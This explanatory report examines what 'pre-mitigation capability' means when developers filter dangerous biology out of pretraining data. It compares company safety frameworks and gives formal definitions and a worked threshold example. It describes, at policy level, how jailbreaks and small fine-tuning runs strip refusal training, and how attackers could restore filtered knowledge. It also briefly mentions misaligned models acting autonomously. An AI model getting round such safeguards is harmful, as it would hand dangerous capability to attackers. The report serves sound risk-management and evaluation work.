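# Pre-mitigation capability when safeguards are built into pretraining

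## Capability tests, safeguards and filtered training data

Pre-mitigation capability is what an AI model can do before its developer applies safeguards. A safeguard, or mitigation, is any measure meant to lower the risk from a model, whether it applies to the training, the model's behaviour or the product around it. Companies that build the most advanced, or frontier, models measure pre-mitigation capability in a few dangerous fields, especially cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The results help them decide how closely to guard the model and on what terms to release it.

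For most safeguards, testing a model "before safeguards" means testing it after training but before the developer switches the protections on. Some developers now also use pretraining data filtering, which means deleting dangerous material from the data before they first train the model. An unfiltered version of the model may never exist, in which case it is unclear what "before safeguards" refers to.

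### From training data to product

A language model is a neural network made of layers of simple processing units, joined by connections whose strengths (the weights) are gradually adjusted in training. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the development of such a model into stages. Developers first collect and clean a very large amount of data, much of it from the internet. In pretraining they run that data through the network, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training they shape how the model responds by training it further on smaller, chosen datasets (fine-tuning) and by rewarding outputs that human raters prefer. Finally, the company builds the model into a product, with features such as a chat window and web search, or releases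 it as an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and modify.

Developers can add safeguards at several stages. They can filter the training data, teach the model to refuse harmful requests during post-training, and add classifiers, which are programs that screen what users type and what the model produces. They can also restrict access. For biology, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) includes identity checks, staged release and blocks on users in sanctioned countries. (The Forum is an industry body whose members in 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.) Classifiers and access rules work only while the developer runs the model on its own servers. Someone who downloads or steals the weights gets only the safeguards built into them through data filtering and refusal training.

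### What a capability test measures

Dangerous-capability tests range from cheap to very expensive. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three common approaches. Testers can compare a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that the company has already judged safe. A common benchmark is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is close to weapons work but not itself hazardous. Testers can also test for a "bottleneck" skill, one that experts believe stands between a would-be attacker and a weapon, such as laboratory competence. Or they can simulate the threat by having novices work through a mock version of the attack's main steps, some with the model and some without, and comparing success rates.

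The results matter because of capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous capability at which a company's safety framework (its published policy for severe risks) requires stronger safeguards or security. The Frontier Model Forum observes in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) that companies' biology thresholds are mostly slight variations on one question: does the model significantly enable people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats? In the Forum's June 2025 report on thresholds, a company first checks whether a model has crossed an "enabling capability threshold", which marks abilities that could lead to extreme harm "if the model is deployed without additional safeguards". This check requires a measure of pre-mitigation capability. If the model has crossed the threshold, the company adds safeguards and then judges the residual risk,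 the risk that remains with them in place.

Testers commonly measure pre-mitigation capability with a helpful-only model (the Forum calls it a "low-refusal model"), a version trained to answer requests without safety refusals. They do this partly because a model that refuses to answer a virology question gets the same mark as one that can't answer it, and they want to tell the two apart.

The other part concerns attackers, because refusal training changes what a model puts out while leaving most of its knowledge in the weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, relays a description of such training as a "wrapper" over existing capabilities. According to the Frontier Model Forum's June 2025 report on mitigations, fine-tuning on a few dozen harmful examples is sometimes enough to undo it. Users can also get past it with adversarial prompts, or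 "jailbreaks"; Bengio and colleagues cite one project that gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. A test that left the refusals on would therefore understate what a determined person could get from the model.

Testers use prompts, tools or fine-tuning to bring out the most a model can do, a practice called elicitation. The Frontier Model Forum would scale that effort to what realistic adversaries could achieve with their resources. It also writes that low-refusal testing makes sense at least until better security and resistance to jailbreaks make safety measures much harder to get around. On this reasoning, testers discount refusals because they are easy to get around. Discounting a safeguard that attackers could not easily remove would need a different argument, and filtering the training data is the leading candidate for such a safeguard.

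### How a filter works

Frontier companies have published little about their filters. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed public account in *Deep Ignorance*, an academic-style experiment. They built a filter for biology and pretrained models on the filtered data. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by frontier standards.

Their pipeline starts with a blocklist of about 6,000 key terms, which a language model extracted from 24,453 documents on weapons-adjacent biology, according to *Deep Ignorance*, a summary by EleutherAI, the research group that led the project. Software then searched more than 400 million training documents for those terms. Documents with fewer than two matches went straight into the training set, which cleared roughly 92% of the pretraining data with almost no compute.

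A word list also flags harmless documents, since "pathogen" appears in school textbooks. So the second stage passes the flagged documents to a classifier, a small text model that the team fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled examples to tell the target material from ordinary biology and general text. The classifier estimates the probability that each document contains target material, and the team removed documents above a fixed cutoff. They replaced these with documents that the blocklist had flagged and the classifier had cleared, which kept the share of scientific text about level. They also made slightly more than one pass through the filtered data, so that filtered and unfiltered models each trained on 550 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process). Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

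Developers can choose how much data to filter out. O'Brien and colleagues compared the blocklist alone with the full two-stage filter on the extra high-quality text that developers add late in training. The blocklist alone removed 9.36% of documents and the two-stage filter removed 4.96%, because the classifier cleared nearly half of the documents the blocklist had flagged.

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic scored every document with a classifier, without first applying a blocklist. They deleted documents that scored above a cutoff and pretrained models from scratch on the rest; moving the cutoff trades safety against usefulness. One result suggests that a classifier's accuracy on sample documents may not predict how well it works as a filter. The most accurate classifier was a prompted version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet,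 which was too expensive to run over the whole corpus. When the team used it as a second check behind a cheaper classifier, the trained model did slightly better on CBRN questions than a model trained with no filter. The researchers suspect that the sample documents, which language models had written, did not resemble real training documents.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens instead of whole documents. Filters of either kind face the problem that much biology is dual-use, useful for both vaccines and weapons. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a dangerous ability may emerge from combinations of harmless-looking text.

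### Filtering and unlearning

Unlearning has the same aim as filtering, but it alters a model after training so that the model loses specific knowledge. One example is circuit breaking, which O'Brien and colleagues used for comparison. It trains small add-on weights so that harmful text no longer produces its usual pattern of internal activity, while the activity for benign text stays the same. Chen and colleagues preferred filtering because it can be hard to eliminate harmful content with existing unlearning methods without damaging other abilities. The Frontier Model Forum notes that targeted fine-tuning can also restore the "unlearned" knowledge with fairly modest effort.

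The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues for filtering on the grounds that a capability the model never learned "cannot be reactivated by a downstream user". This is true, but the user may still be able to teach the model the missing material or paste it into the prompt. The framework acknowledges that filtering does not stop a model from using dangerous information supplied to it.

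For the meaning of "pre-mitigation", a safeguard's durability matters less than whether it leaves an unmitigated model to test. Unlearning starts from a complete model that still has the knowledge to be removed, and the developer can test that model. A developer that filters its pretraining data has no such model unless it pretrains a second one on the unfiltered data. Researchers do this with small models, but at the frontier, Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls the cost of training two separate models prohibitive.

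| Safeguard | What a developer would test to see the capability without it |
|---|---|
| Access rules | The same model, tested in-house |
| Classifiers around the model | The same model with the classifiers off |
| Refusal training | A helpful-only model |
| Unlearning | The copy saved before unlearning |
| Pretraining data filtering | A second model, pretrained on unfiltered data |

The lack of an unfiltered model for comparison is already a practical problem with Evo 2, a biological model whose developers left viral genomes out of its training data. Others have since improved some of its dual-use capabilities by fine-tuning it on viral genomes, but *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that nobody knows how well it would have performed without the filter.

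Developers may eventually be able to avoid the cost of a second training run. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes a way to steer dangerous knowledge into separate modules of the network during training. A developer can then keep or delete each module, so a single training run yields versions with and without the knowledge. The work is experimental, and Anthropic, which collaborated on it, has not used the method in any production model.

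### A score below the threshold

Suppose a developer removes virology papers from its pretraining data because they might make the model more helpful for harmful biology. It then makes a helpful-only version of the model, puts serious effort into elicitation and finds that the model scores below its biology threshold. A board member asks whether that score measures the model's capability before or after safeguards.

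The test can reasonably be considered pre-mitigation, because the testers disabled every safeguard that can be turned off. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a bottleneck test can establish that pre-mitigation risk is low by showing that the model lacks a necessary ability. This model lacks that ability, and the reason makes no difference to a novice using it.

"After" is reasonable too, because the developer filtered the data to lower the risk, which makes filtering a safeguard. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sorts mitigations into five types and places data filtering in the first, "capability limitation", with unlearning and distillation (here, making a specialised model with abilities confined to certain fields). Its biology taxonomy lists filtering as a safeguard that only some member companies' frameworks mention. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*,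 an August 2026 survey from the governance research organisation GovAI, counts filtering among five current safeguard practices. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) groups it with measures that act on a product's inherent characteristics, which come first in risk management.

Even if the filter counts as a mitigation, it is still unclear what the test should measure. The Frontier Model Forum describes a two-stage process in which developers assess capability and then, if the model crosses a threshold, apply mitigations and assess those. But developers have to filter the training data before there is a model to assess, so this mitigation has already altered the result of the first stage.

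If the low score counts as pre-mitigation capability, the model stays under the threshold and the heavier duties never start. If it counts as a post-mitigation score, the developer has to work out what an unfiltered model would have scored, and may owe those duties after all. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared such duties across twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Eleven of the policies cover the security of model weights against theft, all twelve cover safeguards at deployment, and nine set conditions for halting deployment plans. Applying these duties when they aren't needed puts heavy controls on a model whose theft would do little harm, while wrongly waiving them leaves lightly guarded a set of weights that a thief might be able to retrain.

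Filtering training data also affects public reporting. California's Senate Bill 53, in the text that METR reproduces, requires large frontier developers to publish how they define thresholds and assess models against them. A result below the threshold means something different for a model that was weak in biology to begin with than for a strong one whose training data excluded virology.

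## What company safety frameworks mean by capability before safeguards

Each company that publishes a safety framework decides for itself what counts as a safeguard and which version of a model to test. Several companies remove a model's refusals before testing it, but they are much less clear about training data. OpenAI has twice named data filtering as a safeguard without explaining how to measure what a filtered model could do "before" that safeguard.

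### OpenAI's two ratings

In its first Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) planned to rate each frontier model twice, first without its mitigations and then with them, in four fields: cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. Each rating would be low, medium, high or critical. Testers would run the same evaluations on both versions of the model.

OpenAI intended the pre-mitigation rating to reflect the worst case it knew of. Testers would prompt the base model as skilfully as they could. They would also test copies that OpenAI had fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse, "without any mitigations in place". OpenAI planned to repeat these tests during and after training, and whenever a model's effective compute (the amount of computation, adjusted for better algorithms) more than doubled.

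OpenAI used the two ratings for different decisions. If a model was rated high or critical before mitigation, OpenAI would tighten security to stop anyone from stealing it and bypassing its safeguards. Based on the post-mitigation rating, OpenAI would deploy only models at medium or below and continue developing only those at high or below. A model rated high before mitigation and medium after it could therefore be released, under tighter security. This division is sensible for refusals and classifiers, because customers use the model with these protections on, while a thief can remove them.

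OpenAI's examples of mitigations included refusals, limiting access to trusted users and "redacting training data". If OpenAI redacts virology papers before pretraining, even the base model has a mitigation built in, and so do the copies fine-tuned for misuse, which OpenAI wanted to test without mitigations. Nothing in the framework suggests that OpenAI intended to pretrain a second model on the unredacted data.

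Two things could reduce the conflict. OpenAI did not specify which training data it would redact, and if it meant only the fine-tuning examples, the base model would have no mitigation in it. Fine-tuning a copy for biological misuse might also teach it some of the missing virology, which would bring its score closer to an unredacted model's. But OpenAI would have had to make such copies, and according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the later revision, OpenAI ignored that part of the plan.

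The ambiguity would have mattered mainly for security. If a redacted model scores medium but would have scored high with the virology papers left in, its post-mitigation rating is medium whether or not redaction counts as a mitigation, so OpenAI could deploy it. Its pre-mitigation rating is high if redaction counts as a mitigation and medium if it doesn't, and only the high rating requires tighter security. OpenAI wanted that security to keep thieves from circumventing its mitigations, but a thief who copied a redacted model would still have to retrain it to undo the redaction.

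### The 2025 version

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the paired ratings and no longer uses the term "pre-mitigation". It kept two capability thresholds, high and critical, in three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In biology, a model reaches the high threshold if it gives novices with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what they could get from the tools of 2021.

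OpenAI now tests the "deployment candidate", the model it proposes to release. It tries to approximate what the adversary in its threat model (its account of who might do harm and how) could get out of the candidate. Testers therefore use the strongest settings, the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps) and, if necessary, a separate variant that almost never refuses. How far they go depends on the access attackers would have, so they should also fine-tune the model if OpenAI plans to release the weights. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capability because elicitation techniques keep improving.

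This rule fairly clearly implies that OpenAI would measure a filtered model's capability with the filter's effect included, because the filtered model is the deployment candidate and an attacker who can only send it prompts cannot extract virology it never learned. If attackers could fine-tune the weights, testers would also have to find out how much of that knowledge fine-tuning restored.

In the appendix, however, OpenAI groups its safeguards against malicious users under three claims it might make about a product: users cannot elicit the harmful capability ("robustness"), the company would catch them in time ("usage monitoring"), and the people with access won't misuse it ("trust-based access"). Under robustness, OpenAI lists unlearning and training-data filtering to "erase specific risk-enabling knowledge", alongside refusal training and resistance to jailbreaks. It describes the whole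 list as illustrative.

OpenAI's framework lists filtering as a safeguard in the appendix, but its main text treats filtering as part of the capability that testers measure. The order of OpenAI's procedure makes the two hard to combine. Staff first write a Capabilities Report, and the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, OpenAI describes its safeguards in a Safeguards Report. Unlearning can fit this order because staff can apply it after seeing the score, but filtering can't. If the filtered model scores below the high threshold, the group can recommend taking no further action, and OpenAI doesn't have to write the Safeguards Report, where the filter would appear. If the model reaches the threshold, OpenAI could list the filter as a safeguard, but the model reached that score with the filter already in place.

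The listing would make more sense across generations of models. OpenAI might find that one model had crossed the biology threshold, then filter the data for its successor. But the successor would be a new deployment candidate with its own Capabilities Report, and OpenAI does not explain which of the two reports should account for the filter.

Elsewhere in the same appendix, OpenAI treats a model's lack of ability differently when the risk is that a misaligned model might cause severe harm on its own. One possible reply to that risk is that the model can't act autonomously, and in the safeguards column OpenAI writes "Not applicable, as this involves capability evaluation". If OpenAI had treated misuse the same way, a model without virology knowledge would count as less capable, and filtering would not need to be listed as a safeguard.

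The capability classification now triggers more requirements than it did in 2023. A model with high biological capability needs tighter security and, before external release, safeguards against misuse. If a filter keeps the model below the threshold, OpenAI's rules require neither. Releasing the weights or letting customers fine-tune the model would give OpenAI reason to reassess it, since the company gives both as examples of changes that can call for new testing.

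### Why OpenAI stopped repeating the test

Under the 2023 plan, testers would rerun the capability evaluations on the safeguarded model to see whether the risk had fallen. OpenAI calls this approach "flawed" in the 2025 change log and replaces it with an assessment of each safeguard, but gives little further explanation. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* attributes the flaw to jailbreaks, which let users get around safeguards that work most of the time when someone just asks the question. A low score on the repeat test would show how the model responds to an ordinary request, but OpenAI needs to know how hard an attacker must work to get a different response.

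OpenAI now proposes to measure that more directly. For robustness, it suggests recording how often red-teamers (people or programs that attack the system to test it) succeed with given resources, how common jailbreaks have been in earlier products, and the results of jailbreak bounties and benchmarks. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the new version, explains that the Safety Advisory Group reviews the Capabilities Report and the Safeguards Report and assesses the residual risk.

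The argument against the repeat test is convincing for refusals but weaker for filtering. If testers remove the refusals from a filtered model and it still fails the capability test, they learn something about what an attacker could get from it by prompting. They would learn less by counting jailbreaks, because a jailbreak can stop a model from refusing without giving it the knowledge to answer. A more natural way to assess a filter is to run the same capability test on a filtered and an unfiltered model, then measure how much of the lost capability fine-tuning restores. OpenAI mentions neither step in its suggested robustness tests.

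Filtering also fits poorly with another entry in the change log, where OpenAI writes that reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability. Refusals, monitoring and identity checks do not require it, but a data filter lowers risk only by making the model less capable.

### The revision announced in August 2026

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework. This was shortly after it had dealt with a security incident and seen early signs that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the critical threshold for cybersecurity. The revision would bring together its monitoring, alignment and security safeguards "across training and deployment". During training, OpenAI applies these safeguards mainly to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Reinforcement learning comes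 after pretraining, the stage at which data filtering works, and OpenAI did not mention data filtering.

Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* declared that the model had crossed the critical threshold and linked to the April 2025 framework as the one in force. In that framework, OpenAI had said it expected to update the text before any model reached critical capability. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards again, grouped by research, internal deployment and external deployment. As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published a third version of the framework, so the 2025 wording on filtering still applies.

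OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document published in May 2026, covers the company's duties under Californian and EU law. OpenAI continues to use the Preparedness Framework alongside it. The new document does not specify which version of a model OpenAI tests, and it does not mention data filtering. OpenAI does report that it has sometimes treated a model as having reached a threshold because it could not rule this out. The same caution could apply to a model whose developer is unsure how much a filter removed, although OpenAI does not discuss that case.

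### Meta's pre-mitigation baseline

Meta still uses the vocabulary that OpenAI dropped. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the April 2026 revision of an earlier policy, testers typically evaluate a version of the model from "before safety mitigations have been applied". Two executives then rate the model's risk as moderate or lower, high, or critical. This pre-mitigation rating determines the security measures and whether Meta must add safeguards. Meta then assesses the remaining risk and decides whether to release the model.

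The 2025 version of Meta's framework had the rule "Do not release" for a model with a high rating. Meta may now deploy such a model if safeguards bring the risk down to moderate or lower. Because a high pre-mitigation rating now leads to work on safeguards instead of blocking release, the company has less to lose by rating a filtered model as if it had no filter.

Meta says it may prepare a model for testing by making it helpful-only, fine-tuning it on relevant information or tasks, and giving it tools and a large token budget. If Meta might release the weights or offer fine-tuning, it commits to training the model in the dangerous field to try to find the upper limit of its capabilities. It tests the base model to assess cybersecurity risks from internal use and continued development.

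Elsewhere Meta defines the baseline more strictly, as an assessment "before the application of any safeguards". A filtered base model meets that description only if filtering doesn't count as a safeguard, and Meta does not mention filtering. Its examples of mitigations for chemical and biological risks are safety training that makes the model refuse and systems that block risky outputs. Going by those examples, a filtered base model has no safeguards yet, although filtering would be one under the ordinary meaning of "any safeguards".

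Meta's check on whether its mitigations are sufficient also focuses on refusals. In its example, a model must refuse or respond safely to at least 80% of the prompts in BioTIER, a test of how models handle information that could support biological weapons, and to at least 40% under a typical set of adversarial attacks. Meta does not explain how it would grade a filtered model that tries to help but gets the answer wrong.

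One of Meta's procedures could reveal the effect of filtering pretraining data. For each frontier model, staff choose a "reference class" of comparable models, based on factors such as planned computing power and expected capabilities, and compare the new model with it throughout development. A model that kept up with its reference class in chemistry and programming but fell far behind in virology would stand out. Meta presents the comparison as a way to anticipate risks and does not propose using it to estimate what an unfiltered model would have scored.

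### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

Seven of the twelve safety policies in METR's December 2025 collection of extracts included a commitment to elicit a model's full capabilities. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon made this commitment, and xAI did not. Companies revise these policies often, so some commitments may have changed.

Anthropic gave the clearest reason for removing safeguards before a test. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy assumed that jailbreaks and theft of the weights were possible, so Anthropic tested models without safety mechanisms, such as harmlessness training, "that could obscure these capabilities". Filtering the pretraining data prevents a model from acquiring a capability rather than obscuring it, so on this wording testers could reasonably leave the filter in place. But Anthropic also committed to considering how much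 a realistic attacker could gain by fine-tuning, which for a filtered model may include the knowledge that was filtered out.

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used a similar phrase, "absent mitigation measures", to define critical capability levels, the levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigations. The definition doesn't specify which version of a model testers should compare with those levels. On testing, Google DeepMind wrote that it seeks to equip the model with scaffolds and other additions, so that it also assesses the systems people are likely to build with it. Under that rule, a model trained on filtered data could fall below a critical capability level without anyone asking what the filtering had contributed.

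Microsoft's elicitation rule included fine-tuning the model to improve its performance on the capability in question, with effort scaled to the resources of the attackers the company had in mind. Microsoft's lowest level of CBRN risk is harder to interpret, because it covered models that did not respond to queries about such attacks as well as models that responded only with information already public. A safeguarded model would meet the first condition by refusing, and an incapable model might meet the second, so the definition can put both at the same level. Testers have to rely on the elicitation rule to tell them apart.

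Amazon promised "maximal capability evaluations" to find the limits of a model's dangerous abilities. Once an evaluation showed that a model had crossed a threshold, the development team would apply safeguards. This procedure, like OpenAI's, assumes that safeguards come after the test. According to METR, xAI relied more on numerical benchmarks than most of the other companies. That makes the choice of test model especially important, because one can't tell from a benchmark score alone why a model did badly.

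### A condition on the training data

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template that less advanced developers can adapt, includes a condition on training data. A developer may regard its model as safe from catastrophic risk if the model scores below one limit on general benchmarks and another on low-effort tests of dangerous abilities, and if the developer has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data, such as biological sequences. If any of these conditions is not met, the developer must run more intensive evaluations and adopt safeguards to match the results.

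METR uses "specially" to mean more so than for a typical large language model. A developer can therefore meet the condition by training on ordinary web text, including virology papers, without filtering it. The condition seems aimed at models with extra training in biology, which could be weak overall but unusually skilled in one dangerous field.

The limit on general benchmarks has the useful side effect of requiring developers to evaluate strong models for dangerous capabilities even when the training data was filtered. A strong model trained without any virology data might do badly on the biology tests, but its scores in mathematics and programming would put it over the general limit. The filter could still lower its scores in the dangerous-capability evaluations.

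In the fuller evaluations, METR wants evidence that the model robustly cannot do tasks that a dangerous capability would require. Testers should put in as much effort as a malicious actor with the weights and code might, which could include fine-tuning. This standard is hard for a filter to meet because someone with full access to the model can try to undo the filter's effects.

METR's template leaves the limits blank for each developer to fill in and supplies published scores for reference. For BioLP-bench, which tests understanding of laboratory protocols, it lists 38.4% for the average expert and 33% for OpenAI's o1, and it labels the o1 score "post-mitigation". If a developer removes its own model's refusals before testing, comparing the result with o1's could be misleading, because refusals may have lowered o1's score.

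### The wordings compared

The entries for Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI cover the passages on thresholds and elicitation that METR quoted in December 2025.

| Framework | Which version the developer tests | Does it name filtering as a safeguard? | Does it explain how the two fit together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Base model, and copies fine-tuned for misuse with no mitigations | Yes, as "redacting training data" | No |
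| OpenAI, 2025 | Deployment candidate with negligible refusals; also fine-tuned if the weights will be released | Yes, under "Robustness" | No |
| Meta, 2026 | Typically a version before safety mitigations | No | No |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Model without safety mechanisms that could obscure its capabilities | Not in these passages | No |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Model with scaffolds and other additions; "absent mitigation measures" defines the threshold only | Not in these passages | No |
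| Microsoft | Model with prompts, tools or fine-tuning to raise the capability | Not in these passages | No |
| Amazon | Model under "maximal capability evaluations" | Not in these passages | No |
| xAI | Not specified | Not in these passages | No |
| METR's template | Model under low-cost tests first; fuller elicitation if any condition fails | No, but special training on chemical or biological data triggers fuller testing | In part: the general-capability limit applies whatever the training data |

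## Three definitions of pre-mitigation capability for a filtered model

Company frameworks don't specify which score counts as a filtered model's pre-mitigation capability. It could be at least three things: the filtered model's score with its refusals removed, the score it would have had if trained without the filter, or the highest score an attacker could get from it. These definitions can put the same model on different sides of a threshold.

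### The formulas

Let D be the training data just before the developer applies the safety filter F, so that F(D) is the data that remain. The training process T turns a dataset into a model, h turns that model into a helpful-only one by removing refusals, and c is the score on a dangerous-capability test, say from 0 to 100. The score should be an average, because a model can get a single answer right by luck. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on transferring abilities between models, counts a capability as present only if average performance over many questions and prompts is well above a baseline and robust to small changes in wording.

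| Definition | Formula | What the testers do |
|---|---|---|
| As-trained capability | c(h(T(F(D)))) | Filter the data, train, remove refusals, test |
| Counterfactual capability | c(h(T(D))) | Train on the unfiltered data, remove refusals, test |
| Attacker-reachable capability | the maximum of c(a(T(F(D)))) over all operations a that cost no more than b | Attack the filtered model in every affordable way and keep the best score |

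An operation a might be a clever prompt, a round of fine-tuning, a search tool attached to the model, or several of these in a row. The budget b covers money, computing power, data, skill and access to the model. Access matters because a customer of a chat service, for example, cannot read or change the weights.

If the developer applies no filter, F(D) is D, and the as-trained and counterfactual scores are equal. If stripping the refusals is also the most useful thing attackers can do, the attacker-reachable score equals the other two. Testers could then refer to "the pre-mitigation model" without choosing between definitions.

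Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, define a pre-mitigation model as one that has no safety measures and so never refuses a request. A filtered helpful-only model does not refuse requests, but its data filter is a safety measure, so it only partly fits the definition. The mitigations named in the paper are safety training and the screening of inputs and outputs. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues concede that a separate pre-mitigation model "may not always exist", because a developer may train for helpfulness and refusal at the same time. In that case, they want the developer to build a helpful-only model for the test. This takes some extra post-training, whereas building an unfiltered model would take a second pretraining run.

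If removing refusals is within the attacker's budget, the attacker-reachable score is never below the as-trained score, because h is then one of the operations a over which the maximum is taken. A customer who cannot get past the refusals and classifiers may reach less than the as-trained score. A bigger budget cannot lower the attacker-reachable score, because it still covers every operation the smaller budget did.

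Either the counterfactual or the attacker-reachable score can be higher. An attacker who can only strip refusals gets the as-trained score, which will normally be below the counterfactual one. An attacker with a lot of computing power could train the model on the missing virology papers, add laboratory manuals that were never in D, and exceed the counterfactual score. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) measures how much fine-tuning on medical papers a filtered model needs before it predicts such papers as well as an unfiltered one. At one billion parameters, the filtered model needed more than 20 times as many tokens if the developer had also suppressed medical knowledge during pretraining, with training steps that push the model away from predicting medical text. Predicting medical papers is very different from helping with a weapon, but in both cases whether the filtered model catches up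 depends on how many tokens of training the attacker can pay for.

The as-trained and counterfactual scores tend to fall in the expected order, but not always. Chen and colleagues tested a filter that slightly raised the score it was meant to lower.

The comparison between the counterfactual score and the attacker-reachable score is also uneven, because only the attacker-reachable score includes an attacker's work. To measure how much capability a filter keeps from attackers, a tester would have to run the same attacks on T(D) and T(F(D)) and compare the best results.

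### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a company sets its biology threshold at 60. Its model would score 72 if it were trained on unfiltered data and tested with refusals removed. The company filters virology out of the training data, and the resulting model scores 48. With a search tool and a small amount of fine-tuning, the filtered model reaches 63.

| Definition | Score | Verdict at a threshold of 60 |
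|---|---|---|
| As-trained | 48 | Below: no further duties |
| Counterfactual | 72 | Above: safeguards and tighter security |
| Attacker-reachable | 63 | Above: safeguards and tighter security |

The filter lowered the score by 24 points, and the attacker recovered 15 of them. Only the attacker-reachable and counterfactual scores trigger duties here, and their agreement depends on where the threshold is set. If the threshold were 65, only the counterfactual score would trigger duties.

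The attacker-reachable verdict also depends on how the company releases the model. Suppose the company offers only a chat service, and search without fine-tuning raises the score from 48 to 55, which is below the threshold. If the company later offers fine-tuning, the same weights are above the threshold. The counterfactual score is 72 in both cases.

A less thorough tester might also have found only a 58-point attack and passed the model.

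### Scoring the model that exists

The case for the as-trained score has three premises. First, security and deployment duties exist to control the risk from an actual model. Second, nobody can steal or misuse an unfiltered model that the company never trained. Third, a helpful-only test with enough elicitation shows what the filtered model can do. If all of this is right, a company whose model has little knowledge of virology has no reason to guard it as if it had a lot.

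The claim that only the filtered model exists is hard to dispute. The company may still have the unfiltered data and could later train a model on it, but that would be a new model with its own test.

The premise about testing is weaker. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote et al., 2025) describes models that gave nearly the same outputs but differed greatly in how fast they could regain missing knowledge. In one experiment, Korean stood in for the dangerous subject. The team trained one model of 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second on the English alone, which amounts to perfect filtering. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on both English and Korean text until the two behaved almost identically. When they fine-tuned both on Korean for 500 steps, the bilingual model learned the language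 much faster. A third model, trained from random weights to copy the same outputs, learned it about as slowly as the English-only one.

These models had nearly equal as-trained scores but very different attacker-reachable scores. The result is encouraging for filtering, since the model that had never seen Korean was among the hard ones to retrain. But a tester can't judge a model's danger from an as-trained score of 48 alone. They also need to know how the model came to score 48, or else attack it and measure the attacker-reachable score.

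The mistake could be harmful when a company publishes weights. Bowen and colleagues describe four combinations of test results, one of which is a model that lacks dangerous capabilities before mitigation and refuses strongly after it. They consider such a model likely safe even for open-weight release, because it stays safe if someone gets round the mitigations, though they add that tests can miss capabilities. If the company in the example used its as-trained score in this scheme, it would feel free to publish the weights, and anyone with a search tool and a small fine-tuning budget could then have the 63-point model.

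The "safety gap" has a similar limitation. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) defines it as the difference in effective dangerous capability before and after someone removes a model's safeguards. The toolkit removes them by fine-tuning or by disabling the model's refusal mechanism directly. The gap grew with model size in Llama-3 and Qwen2.5, two families of open-weight models. For a filtered model, though, both measurements come from the filtered weights, so the gap would include the capability that refusals had hidden but none of the 24 points that the filter removed.

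### Scoring the model without its filter

The counterfactual score rests on the principle that a company should not be able to cite a safeguard's success as proof that it never needed one. A company could do this if its filter lowered the model's measured score below the threshold.

A software fault could let half the virology papers back into the next training run, or a new team could drop the filter because it slows down data processing. A company that recorded only the 48 would have no warning that its training recipe produces a 72 without the filter. Bowen and colleagues, writing about refusals, similarly want companies to measure how well mitigations work even on models that are harmless without them, because later models will be more capable. For a filter, the corresponding measurement is the counterfactual score minus the as-trained score.

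The argument assumes that a hazard should still count in the rating after a mitigation addresses it, and that the filter is a mitigation. Safety engineers might object to applying the first assumption to filtering. If a factory replaces a toxic solvent with a harmless one, inspectors don't rate the factory as though it still used the toxic one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* groups filtering with measures of this kind, which change the product itself. On that view, the company has no hazard left to rate because it has removed it.

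How well the analogy works depends on how much the filter removes. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough), uses CBRN capability as an example of a risk that designers cannot fully eliminate by design, because pretraining data are too vast. It treats what remains as residual risk that later safeguards must reduce. The factory also has no attacker who can put the solvent back. The principle still mostly applies when a filter removes only part of a hazard and attackers can restore some of what was removed.

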